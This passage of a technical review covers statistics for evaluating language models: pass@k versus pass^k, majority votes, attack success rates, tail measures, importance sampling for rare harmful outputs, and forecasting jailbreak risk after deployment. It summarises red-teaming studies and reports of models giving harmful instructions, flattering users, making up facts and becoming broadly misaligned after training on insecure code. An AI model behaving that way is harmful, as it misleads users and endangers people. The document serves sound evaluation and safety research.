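| Success rate on each prompt | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every prompt | 99.97% | 32.8% | over 99.99% | 1.2% |
| 90% on eight prompts in nine, 0% on the ninth | 88.9% | 52.5% | 88.9% | 10.8% |
| 100% on four prompts in five, 0% on the fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If some prompts are easy and others impossible, retrying helps less than the average success rate suggests, but the model is also more consistent than that rate suggests. An evaluator therefore has to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each prompt and then average each measure across prompts. Raising the overall success rate to the power $k$ gives the right pass^k only if all prompts are equally hard, and otherwise gives a figure that is too low. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends using the gap between this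 figure and the correct pass^k as a diagnostic, because a large gap means repeated trials don't behave like independent draws at a single rate.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task twenty times. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5% and succeeded on all twenty runs for 47.5% of tasks, a measure called pass^20. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Kimi-K3's average was 57.4%, nine points lower, but its pass^20 was 17.6%, thirty points lower. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks, but its pass^20 was only 10.9%.

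How the evaluator estimates pass^k also matters. If $c$ of $n$ outputs for a prompt succeed, the unbiased estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The pass^k estimate is the chance that $k$ different outputs, picked at random from the $n$ sampled, are all successes. With 16 successes in 20 outputs, this gives a pass^5 of 28.2%, while $(16/20)^5$ gives 32.8%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that the simpler calculation is too high on average, because it can count the same successful output more than once.

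When $k$ equals $n$, the unbiased estimate for a task is 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the benchmark figure should correspond to a whole number of tasks, but Kimi-K3's 17.6% would be 89.2 tasks out of 507. Some runs may be missing, or Li and colleagues may have used the simpler calculation, which counts a task that succeeded in 19 of 20 runs as 0.36 of a success. If they used the simpler calculation, the true figures are lower than those reported.

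Comparing several values of $k$ can also show what training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu analysed the same benchmark for Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning. The average success rate rose clearly, but at five and twenty attempts the difference between the two versions was within the error margin. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that the average and pass@$k$ can even move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a model goes from 10% success on every problem to 100% on half of them and 0% on the rest. Its average rises from 10% to 50%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

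Pass@k has a further weakness at large $k$, where it comes close to counting the prompts on which success is possible, however unlikely. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points this out and proposes Cover@τ instead, the share of prompts with a success rate of at least τ. At a τ of 85%, the three models in the table score 0%, 88.9% and 80%. Plotting Cover@τ for every τ shows the full spread of success rates, and the area under the curve equals the average success rate.

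### Greedy outputs, majority votes and attack success rates

A greedy output shows none of the variation between samples, and it may not be typical. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a request are refusals that begin with "I", and the other 60% are harmful answers that begin with one of three other words, each of which starts 20% of all answers. Greedy decoding picks "I", the most common first word, and refuses every time, although most sampled outputs are harmful.

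A majority vote pushes each prompt's success rate towards 0 or 100%. If a model is right 80% of the time on a question, the majority of five outputs is right 94% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. The voted rate is suitable if users also get the majority answer from five outputs, but if they get single outputs, it hides the minority of failures. Majority labels caused the same problem in Larsen's study of refusals.

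Safety evaluations often report an *attack success rate*, usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a harmful answer. This rate can depend heavily on how many attempts count as one attack. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working on every request, the rate rises from 2% with one attempt per request to about 64% with fifty. If the attack always works on 2% of requests and never on the others, the rate stays at 2% however many attempts are made. The rate also counts all successes equally, so an insulting joke counts as much as a working recipe for a nerve agent if the grader flags both.

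### Averages pooled over categories

Suppose a model answers 5% of the harmful requests in a test with ten equally large categories. It could be answering 5% in each category, or half of the requests about weapons and none in the other nine categories.

Real models show differences of this kind on the office tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall success rates, at 66.5% and 65.4%. But GPT-5.4 succeeded 68.1% of the time on travel bookings, compared with 50.0% for Claude Opus 5, while Claude Opus 5 led by 66.2% to 54.6% on support for a consulting firm's staff. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, averaged 32.1%, but it succeeded 68.6% of the time on retail tasks and 8.3% on car insurance, so a car insurer relying on the average would expect about four times as many successes as it would get.

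A model can improve on average in every category and still get worse at individual tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, reinforcement learning raised the average in all five business areas, by between 3.9 and 14.5 percentage points. The success rate rose on 291 of the 507 individual tasks, stayed the same on 90 and fell on 126. Only 164 of the 417 changes were outside their 95% error margins, so some of the losses are surely noise. The published counts don't show how many of those 164 changes were losses.

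### When a mean is enough

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that using means made almost no difference to their conclusions. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, drew 720 outputs from each version, and had a grader model score them from 0 to 10. One test compared the two versions' mean scores, and another compared the share of outputs scoring below 3.

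The mean-based and proportion-based tests gave the same result for all 23 combinations of model and random seed, and both detected misalignment in seven. After correction for making 23 comparisons, they differed on one combination. The mean-based test then detected misalignment in six and the proportion-based test in five.

This is good evidence that the choice of test matters little when the effect is large. In the seven positive cases, the mean fell by between 1.0 and 4.4 points on a ten-point scale. With smaller effects, the two tests could give different results. Suppose the secure version averages 9 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the insecure version is the same except that 1% of its outputs score 0. The mean falls by 0.09 points. With 720 independent outputs from each version, the mean-based test has about an 18% chance of detecting the change, compared with about 93% for the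 proportion-based test. If instead every output scored 0.3 points lower, the mean-based test would nearly always detect the change, but the proportion-based test would not, because no scores would drop below 3.

The mean and the share of very low scores can lead to the same conclusion about whether a model changed and still give different information. On eight free-form questions, GPT-4o averaged 84.1 out of 100 after training on insecure code and 95.7 after training on secure code. The shares of outputs scoring below 30 were 7.5% and 0.2%. The difference in means looks moderate, but the share of bad answers was nearly forty times as high after training on insecure code. Together, the figures also show that the ordinary answers were worse, because they averaged at most about 91 even if every bad answer scored 0. The drop in the mean varied between questions, from 32 points when the model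 was asked for its wish to 2 points when a user complained about her husband.

A mean is enough when the evaluator cares about a total and good outputs can make up for bad ones. For example, she can calculate the cost or running time of a million requests by multiplying the mean by the number of requests. For yes/no labels, the mean is the failure rate, which is enough to predict the number of failures over the same mix of prompts. The mean also works for comparing models when she has reason to believe that a change moves all scores by a similar amount. It is not enough when a rare output could be catastrophic, because good outputs can't make up for the harm.

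### A settled mean and an unknown tail

A mean score can settle long before a rare failure appears in the sample. Suppose a model's scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, except that one output in a thousand scores 0. After 36 outputs, the standard error of the mean is under 2 points, but the chance of having seen a zero is only 3.5%. If the sample includes none, the evaluator can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 8%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one zero would require about 3,000 outputs, and even then the zeros would lower the mean by less than a tenth of a point on average.

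Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found a related pattern in real models. They asked a model to assign probabilities to 300 American airports as travel destinations and repeated the question up to twenty times. The most probable destinations stabilised early, while the list of unlikely ones kept growing. For travellers from Fort Wayne, a single answer included 16 destinations and twenty answers together included 42. After the first five answers, successive answers differed more than twice as much on the less probable destinations as on the top five.

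The parallel is loose, because each answer was a whole distribution stated by the model, not one choice drawn from it, and Huang and colleagues tracked the most probable outcomes instead of a mean score. They also say they would expect larger relative disagreement in the tail, because small probabilities are noisy when rescaled. The main outcomes were "settled" only in a relative sense, since only 36 of the 74 pairs of answers they compared had exactly the same top five. Still, their advice that a few samples are enough to identify the main outcomes but not to describe the tail fits the calculation.

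### What to report instead, and how many outputs it takes

The easiest improvement is to publish counts. "Three failures in 1,000 outputs, from 200 prompts" takes no more sampling than "0.3%", and it lets a reader calculate a confidence interval (0.06% to 0.87% if the outputs are independent). Giving the number of failures for each prompt also shows whether they came from one prompt or several. An evaluator needs about $3/p$ outputs to see one failure at a rate of $p$, and about $100/p$ to measure the rate to within about a tenth of its value (see the formulas given earlier).

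For graded scores, the evaluator can report low quantiles. The 5% quantile is the score that 5% of outputs fall below. With 1,000 outputs, her estimate is about the 50th lowest score, and a 95% interval runs from roughly the 37th lowest to the 64th. This interval needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires at least 72 outputs for the 5% quantile and 368 for the 1% quantile.

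A quantile still ignores how bad the scores below it are. *Expected shortfall*, a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst share $\alpha$ of outputs it is

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q(u)\,du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the quantile at $u$. To estimate it from a sample, she sorts the scores and averages the lowest $\alpha n$ of them. It separates the two models from earlier that had equal means and standard deviations.

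| Summary | Scores 60 or 100 equally often | Scores 85, or 0 once in 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 20 |
| 10% quantile | 60 | 85 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 60 | 35 |

The 10% quantile makes the second model look safer because its zeros, which make up only 6% of outputs, lie below the cut-off. The average of the worst 10% includes them.

Expected shortfall is expensive because it uses so few of the scores. Its standard error is approximately

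$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)(Q(\alpha)-\mathrm{ES}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the worst share. Suppose the worst 1% of outputs have a standard deviation of 20 and average 15 points below the 1% quantile. With 1,000 outputs, she would be averaging ten scores, with a standard error of about 8 points. Reducing this to 2 points would take about 15,600 outputs, while an ordinary mean with a standard deviation of 20 would need only 100. Failures much rarer than $\alpha$ also get diluted. One zero in 10,000 outputs lowers the average of the worst 1% by at most a single point on a 100-point scale. The worst scores are also where the grader's mistakes collect, so she should read those outputs before publishing the figure.

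Plotting all the scores requires no extra outputs. For a plot of the share of outputs at or below each score, 738 independent outputs are enough for 95% confidence that the whole curve lies within five percentage points of the true one. Getting within one point takes about 18,400 outputs. Readers can misread a plot too. And a sample of 738 outputs still has a 48% chance of containing no case of a failure that occurs in one in a thousand outputs.

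A researcher can plot the spread of success rates across prompts alongside the spread expected from chance, so that readers can see how much of the variation comes from the prompts.

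## Estimating failure rates too low for direct sampling

Measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000 by direct counting, to within a tenth of its value, takes about a million outputs. *Importance sampling* can reduce the number of outputs needed. The evaluator samples from a changed distribution, the *proposal distribution*, in which failures are common, and then corrects the estimate for the change.

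### Importance sampling by hand

Let $P(o)$ be the probability that the model gives output $o$, and $Q(o)$ the probability that the proposal gives it. As before, $B(o)$ is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(o)$ leaves the failure rate $r$ unchanged:

$$r = \sum_o P(o)B(o) = \sum_o Q(o)\,\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}\,B(o)$$

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal, with each failure counting as $w(o) = P(o)/Q(o)$ instead of 1. This ratio is the output's *weight*. The estimate from $n$ draws is therefore

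$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(o_i)\,B(o_i)$$

On average it equals the true rate, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the model can.

Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and the proposal fails on one output in ten. For simplicity, assume the proposal makes every failing output exactly 1,000 times as probable, so each failure has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the proposal contains about 100 failures. Their weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives approximately the true rate of 0.0001. The number of failures varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the relative error is a little under 10%. Direct sampling would need about 1.1 million outputs to achieve the same relative error.

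For rare failures, sampling from the proposal reduces the number of outputs needed by a factor of roughly one divided by the average weight of a failure, with failures averaged in the proportions the original model produces them. In the example, this factor is 1/0.001, or about a thousand. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model. Every draw would then have weight $r$, so one output would be enough to determine the rate. Building that proposal requires already knowing which outputs fail and how often, so practical methods try to approximate it.

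Real failures also have unequal weights. If 99 of the 100 failures had a weight of 0.001 and the last had a weight of 0.1, that one output would supply about half of the estimate. A common check is the effective number of cases, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is 100 when all the weights are equal but only about 4 in this example.

Long outputs make this worse, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each token adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the logarithm of the weight, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 after 100 tokens. If the logarithm is also normally distributed, the effective number of cases is then about 37% of the actual number. After 900 tokens, the standard deviation is 3 and the effective number is about 0.01% of the actual number. A proposal that works well for short answers could therefore be useless for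 an agent's long sequence of actions.

### A failure that the proposal almost never produces

Now suppose the model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 5 in 100,000. In one kind it gives harmful instructions openly, and in the other it hides them in a story. The proposal raises the open kind to 10% of outputs but produces the hidden kind only once in ten million.

A sample of 1,000 outputs from this proposal again contains about 100 failures, all of the open kind, each with a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is about 0.005%, with a 95% interval from about 0.0041% to 0.0059%. The true rate is 0.01%, more than ten standard errors above the estimate. The effective number of cases is still 100, so that check does not reveal the error either.

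The estimate is still unbiased, in that its average over many runs equals the true failure rate. About one run in 10,000 includes a failure of the hidden kind, which has a weight of 500 and raises the estimate to about 50%. These rare estimates are far too high, and they offset the thousands that are too low. An evaluator who runs the test once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

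A standard precaution is to draw some of the outputs from the original model. If a random 10% come from it, the mixture produces every output at least a tenth as often as the original does, so no weight can exceed 10. One hidden failure would then raise the estimate to about 1% instead of 50%. But the mixture produces a hidden failure only about once in 200,000 draws, so a sample of 1,000 will still almost certainly contain none.

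### A modified model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues, who drew 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests, developed an importance sampling method to avoid such large samples. Their proposal distribution is the tested model with its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) altered to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but it also moves the proposal further from the original model and makes the importance weights more uneven.

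Two more settings keep the proposal close to the original model. One mixes the two models' probabilities for each next token. The other switches to the original model after a chosen number of tokens. After the switch, the proposal's probabilities match the original model's, so only the tokens before it affect the weight.

Mixing token by token limits the weights less than mixing whole outputs does. If the original model has a share $\alpha$ of the mixture at each step, the weight of an output of $T$ tokens can be as high as $(1/\alpha)^T$. With equal shares and twenty tokens, this maximum is about a million, whereas drawing half of the outputs entirely from the original model would cap the weight at 2. Switching early lowers the maximum, because only the tokens before the switch count towards $T$.

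To choose the three settings, Angell and colleagues use the *cross-entropy method*. The ideal proposal is $Q^*(o) = P(o)B(o)/r$. A standard measure of how far a proposal $Q_\phi$ with settings $\phi$ lies from it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\,\|\,Q_\phi) = \sum_o Q^*(o)\ln Q^*(o) - \sum_o Q^*(o)\ln Q_\phi(o)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the settings. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the second sum, and the unknown $r$ is only a constant factor that can be dropped. The researchers generate outputs under randomly chosen settings and pick the $\phi$ that maximises

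$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(o_i)\,B(o_i)\,\ln Q_\phi(o_i)$$

They collect some failures, weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it, and choose the settings that make those failures most probable. They can try other settings without generating new outputs, by recomputing the probabilities of the existing ones. They did this on a tenth of the requests and used the resulting settings for all of them.

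With 1,000 outputs per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also tested two milder behaviours, flattering the user and making up facts, with twenty leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with flattery, the rarer behaviour.

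The comparison covers only the easier part of the problem, though, because Angell and colleagues left out every request that produced no harmful output in 10,000 direct samples. For Olmo-3-7B, that removed about 82% of the requests. It also distorts the reference figures, because a request with a true rate of one in 10,000 stays in the comparison only if it produced at least one failure. The direct estimates for those that remain average about 1.6 in 10,000.

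Some of the published estimates are far too low for the researchers to check. One request had an estimated failure rate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and confirming even that such a failure occurs would take about 600 billion direct samples. If the modified model missed a more common kind of failure, the true rate could be much higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was exactly zero because none of the sampled outputs failed, while a paraphrase had an estimated rate of 14%. When the estimate is zero, the rule of three gives an upper bound only on the modified model's failure rate, and the original could fail more often in some way that the modification suppresses.

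The high estimates have better support. For each request, the researchers drew 200 direct samples from the paraphrase with the highest estimate, and the share of harmful outputs was in line with that estimate. In another check, on 100 requests with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful output on 11% of the original requests and on 61% of the worst paraphrases.

Grader errors can distort the estimate more here than in direct sampling. In the worked example, the weights of the 100 real failures add up to 0.1. If the grader also wrongly flags one ordinary refusal that both models produce equally often, that refusal has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate from 0.01% to 0.11%. An evaluator should read the flagged outputs with the highest weights before trusting the estimate.

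The method also needs access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations, where the weight is multiplied across turns, but leave testing them to future work.

### Learning which prompts fail

The same mathematics works when the randomness comes from the choice of prompt. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each version several times, and failed if its majority answer was wrong or there was a tie.

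The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came from versions in which the water part of the ratio was 1. The model tended to add a needless conversion between cups and teaspoons. In a juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. It repeatedly calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures came from fields of 35 units. Kim and colleagues chose these three as illustrations, but the spread of failures was very uneven in most of the combinations they examined.

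This variant of the cross-entropy method learns where to sample. It starts with all values of each parameter equally likely and draws a batch of versions. It then moves each value's probability a tenth of the way towards that value's weighted share of the failures. After ten rounds, it mixes in some of the original uniform distribution so that no weight becomes too large.

The sugar problem shows how this works and why the savings are often modest. The water part of the ratio can take 15 values, so the value 1 starts with a probability of 6.7%. If 86% of the failures in every round were at that value, its probability would rise to about 58% after ten rounds. Failures there would have a weight of about 0.11. The remaining 14% of failures would have a weight of about 2.2, because the proposal would now sample the other values less often. The average weight would be about 0.41, a saving of only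 2.4 times. Failures were also concentrated at certain values of other parameters, and the measured saving was 6.9 times.

| Model and problem | Answers per vote | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lengths of fish | 4 | 0.150% | 3.7 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lengths of fish | 16 | 0.061% | 16.4 times |
| gpt-oss-20b, juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 16 | 2.59% | none |
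| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 8 | 0.127% | 2.8 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |

The 156-fold saving highlighted in the abstract is an outlier. The next highest is 17-fold, and the median across the 17 combinations with the largest votes is 4.6-fold. The outlier may be due to having fewer scattered failures, which have the heavy weights. In the last two rows, going from eight answers per vote to sixteen lowered the failure rate by only a quarter but removed many of these failures. If just 1% of failures had a weight of 10, the saving could not be more than tenfold.

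This dependence on voting makes the savings less applicable to safety tests. A majority vote hides occasional failures, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well without one. The savings are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the best result over several batch sizes. The researchers kept only settings whose intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time, which they could check because they already had a good estimate of that rate from a very large resampled dataset. An evaluator who doesn't know the rate would have to choose the settings in advance.

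The method can't start without failures to learn from, because a batch that contains none leaves the proposal unchanged. Kim and colleagues had to leave out nine of the 27 pairs of model and problem (four for gpt-oss and five for Gemini) because they found no failures among the 100,000 versions. For these they could give only an ordinary upper bound on the failure rate, about 5 in a million. The lowest rate they measured by importance sampling was 0.017%. The "five nines" of the title, a success rate of 99.999%, means a failure rate of 0.001%. The paper therefore reports upper bounds below that level but no measured failure rate near it.

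The method also treats the parameters as independent. Suppose a problem has two parameters with ten values each, and the model fails only when the two values are equal. Each value of either parameter then accounts for a tenth of the failures, so the method would keep sampling evenly. The estimate would still be correct, but the method would save no samples compared with direct sampling, even though all the failures lie in a tenth of the space.

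The measured failure rates show why the effort can be worthwhile. On the fish problem, with sixteen answers per vote, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen's failure rate of 0.061% was 2.4 times gpt-oss's 0.025%. The models' ranking also varies between problems, since gpt-oss was more reliable than Gemini on the fish problem but failed about eight times as often on a dice problem.

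### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes an earlier project at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate rates as low as one in a billion. They wanted to know whether an evaluator could estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example of it.

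Wu and Hilton's models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens in eight styles, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, with each token drawn independently. A run counted as a "failure" if the model's most probable next token was a particular target token. To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model in each style and picked 256 targets with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could then use 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once.

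Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs. The first treated each position separately and raised the probability of tokens that tended to make the target output more likely. The second took a random walk through the space of inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that made the target more likely. It could therefore find combinations of tokens that had an effect only when they appeared together.

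The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations. The more elaborate one records the activations just before the model's final step for a sample of ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns $n$ records into $n^2$, so 65,536 runs could yield about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these combined records that would produce the target. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculates the probability that the gap falls to zero.

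Wu and Hilton illustrate the appeal of extrapolation with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose input nobody can work out from its output. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is practically impossible, so any method that searches for one would estimate the hash's probability as zero. But the probability is easy to estimate without a search, because the outputs behave like random numbers. A language model might likewise have a failure whose trigger is too obscure for any search to find.

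In the experiments, however, both importance sampling methods beat both kinds of extrapolation, and the bell curve method was barely better than giving the same answer for every target. Of the two searches, the position-by-position search did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

### How the scoring changed the ranking

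That ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true rate $r$ and an estimate $\hat r$, their penalty was

$$\frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For an estimate of zero it is infinite, and the searches often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, which turned zeros into small positive numbers. They fitted the formula using the true rates of other targets, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice.

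Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. They designed a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and can be adjusted to set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also added a new method that starts with a population of artificial activations and ranks them by how close they come to producing the target. It discards the lowest-ranked, replaces them with slightly altered copies of the others, and repeats until the remaining activations produce the target. If half are kept each round and the process takes thirty rounds, the estimate is $0.5^{30}$, about one in a billion.

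The searches often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets. Recombining activations avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for these targets, because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their errors varied more from target to target.

Which method did best therefore depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing for catastrophic failures might prefer a method with this tendency. That seems reasonable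 for deciding which failures to investigate first, but an estimate that is too high by an unknown factor is a poor basis for comparing two models.

The "true" rates were uncertain for the rarest targets. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain about four hits, so the reference rate has a relative error of about 48%. This is much smaller than the methods' own errors, but it makes comparisons on these targets less precise.

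Activation methods may also count artificial activations that no actual text would produce, and so assign a nonzero probability to something that can't happen. More computing power can't fix this. Both papers studied only single tokens, independent random inputs and models of at most four layers. Nobody has shown that extrapolation gives useful estimates for whole harmful answers from a large model.

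### Lower bounds that can't be too high

Nazeri and colleagues look for a lower bound that the failure rate certainly exceeds, rather than estimating the rate itself. For a prompt asking Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, one such bound was the 4 in ten million mentioned earlier.

The possible outputs for a prompt form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. If one harmful branch has a probability of 3 in ten million and a separate one has a probability of 1 in ten million, their combined probability is 4 in ten million. Unexplored branches can only add to this, so the sum is a lower bound on the probability of harmful output and needs no confidence level.

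The program expands the branches that look most promising, based on their probability and on how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful answers. Choosing branches poorly wastes computation but doesn't invalidate the bound. The program can also stop at a partial output that the grader already marks as harmful and count all its continuations at once, assuming that the grader would mark them as harmful too.

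Without this shortcut, the bounds would be almost useless for long outputs. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one half, the complete output has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and a search would have to find about $10^{24}$ such outputs for their total probability to reach one in a million. Even with the shortcut, some of the bounds are tiny. For Phi-4 on a similar prompt, the bound was about 3 in 100 trillion at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 0.2. These are valid lower bounds, but the true failure rate could still be one in a trillion or one in a hundred.

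A developer would need an upper bound on the failure rate to call a model safe, but the search gives no new one. In principle, one could be calculated by adding up the probabilities of harmless outputs. But to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the search would have to find complete harmless outputs with a total probability of more than 99.9999%. The only upper bound in the paper is the Clopper-Pearson bound from direct sampling.

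Output scouting, which Andrew Bell and Joao Fonseca proposed in 2024, is only a way to find examples of failures. They imagine an auditor who can query a model about a thousand times and wants to find catastrophic answers, such as telling an employer that it is fine to fire someone for being pregnant. Ordinary sampling would mostly return the model's usual answers. Output scouting is designed to produce fluent answers across a chosen range of probabilities, including unlikely ones. Bell and Fonseca found many catastrophic answers from two models this way. The share of such answers in a scouted sample isn't a failure rate, because the method deliberately over-represents unlikely outputs.

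### What each method needs and what it can miss

The choice of method often comes down to how much access the evaluator has.

| Method | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Outputs only | Failures much rarer than one in $n$ |
| Modified model (Angell and colleagues) | Internals and token probabilities | Failures that the modified model rarely produces |
| Learned prompt sampling (Kim and colleagues) | Outputs, and prompts with known probabilities | Failures too rare to appear in the first batches |
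| Input search (Wu and Hilton) | Internals, and prompts with known probabilities | Failures with triggers that the search can't find |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | Internals | Whether any real prompt causes the failure |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Internals and token probabilities | All failures on unexplored branches |
| Output scouting | Token probabilities | Failures outside the scouted outputs, and the rate itself |

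Outside evaluators of commercial models usually see only outputs, sometimes with the probabilities of a few top tokens. They can therefore use only direct sampling and the method of Kim and colleagues, who used it on a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But that method needs prompts built from a template. It can't estimate the rate of rare failures on one fixed prompt, and it can't be used on real users' messages because there is no formula for their probabilities.

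A developer could use any of these methods on its own model, and combining them guards against some of the errors. If two proposals built in different ways give different estimates, at least one is missing some failures or needs more samples. Similar estimates are some evidence that both are accurate, but both proposals may miss the same kind of failure.

Direct sampling is the only check in the table that doesn't depend on a guess about what the failures look like. In the example with open and hidden failures, about 60,000 direct outputs would have a 95% chance of including at least one hidden failure, compared with the 1.1 million needed to measure the overall rate precisely. Reading one hidden failure is enough to show that the proposal was incomplete. If the hidden failure occurred only once in a hundred million outputs, the same check would take 300 million outputs.

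## Forecasting deployment failures from a small test

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails on prompts that the evaluator already has or can generate by formula. After release, users will send many more prompts than the evaluator tested, and some will be riskier than any in the test. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast how risky the riskiest of those prompts will be.

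The proposal relies on the information in a test with no failures. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 jailbreaks once each and none works. Their elicitation probabilities may still differ greatly. One jailbreak might succeed once in a billion attempts and another once in ninety. Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probabilities in a set of prompts tend to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger. The evaluator can therefore measure how they rise from the top 1% to the top 0.1% of her prompts and extend the trend to the top 0.001%, roughly where the worst of 100,000 prompts will lie.

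### Three measures of deployment risk

For $n$ prompts with elicitation probabilities $p(x_1), \dots, p(x_n)$, the paper defines three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest of the $n$ elicitation probabilities.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once, or $1-\prod_i (1-p(x_i))$.

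Worst-query risk, the share of prompts above a threshold, and aggregate risk can differ widely for the same model. If each of 10,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.05%, the worst-query risk is only 0.05% and no prompt comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 99.3%. Worst-query risk matters most when someone who finds an effective jailbreak can share it, and aggregate risk matters most when a single failure would be a disaster.

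### From ten scores to a forecast

The method first converts each elicitation probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The inner logarithm spreads out small probabilities, which would otherwise crowd together near zero. The outer logarithm keeps forecasts below 100%, because $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$ converts any score back to a probability between 0 and 1. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1.1% has a score of −1.51, and 50% has a score of 0.37.

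Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

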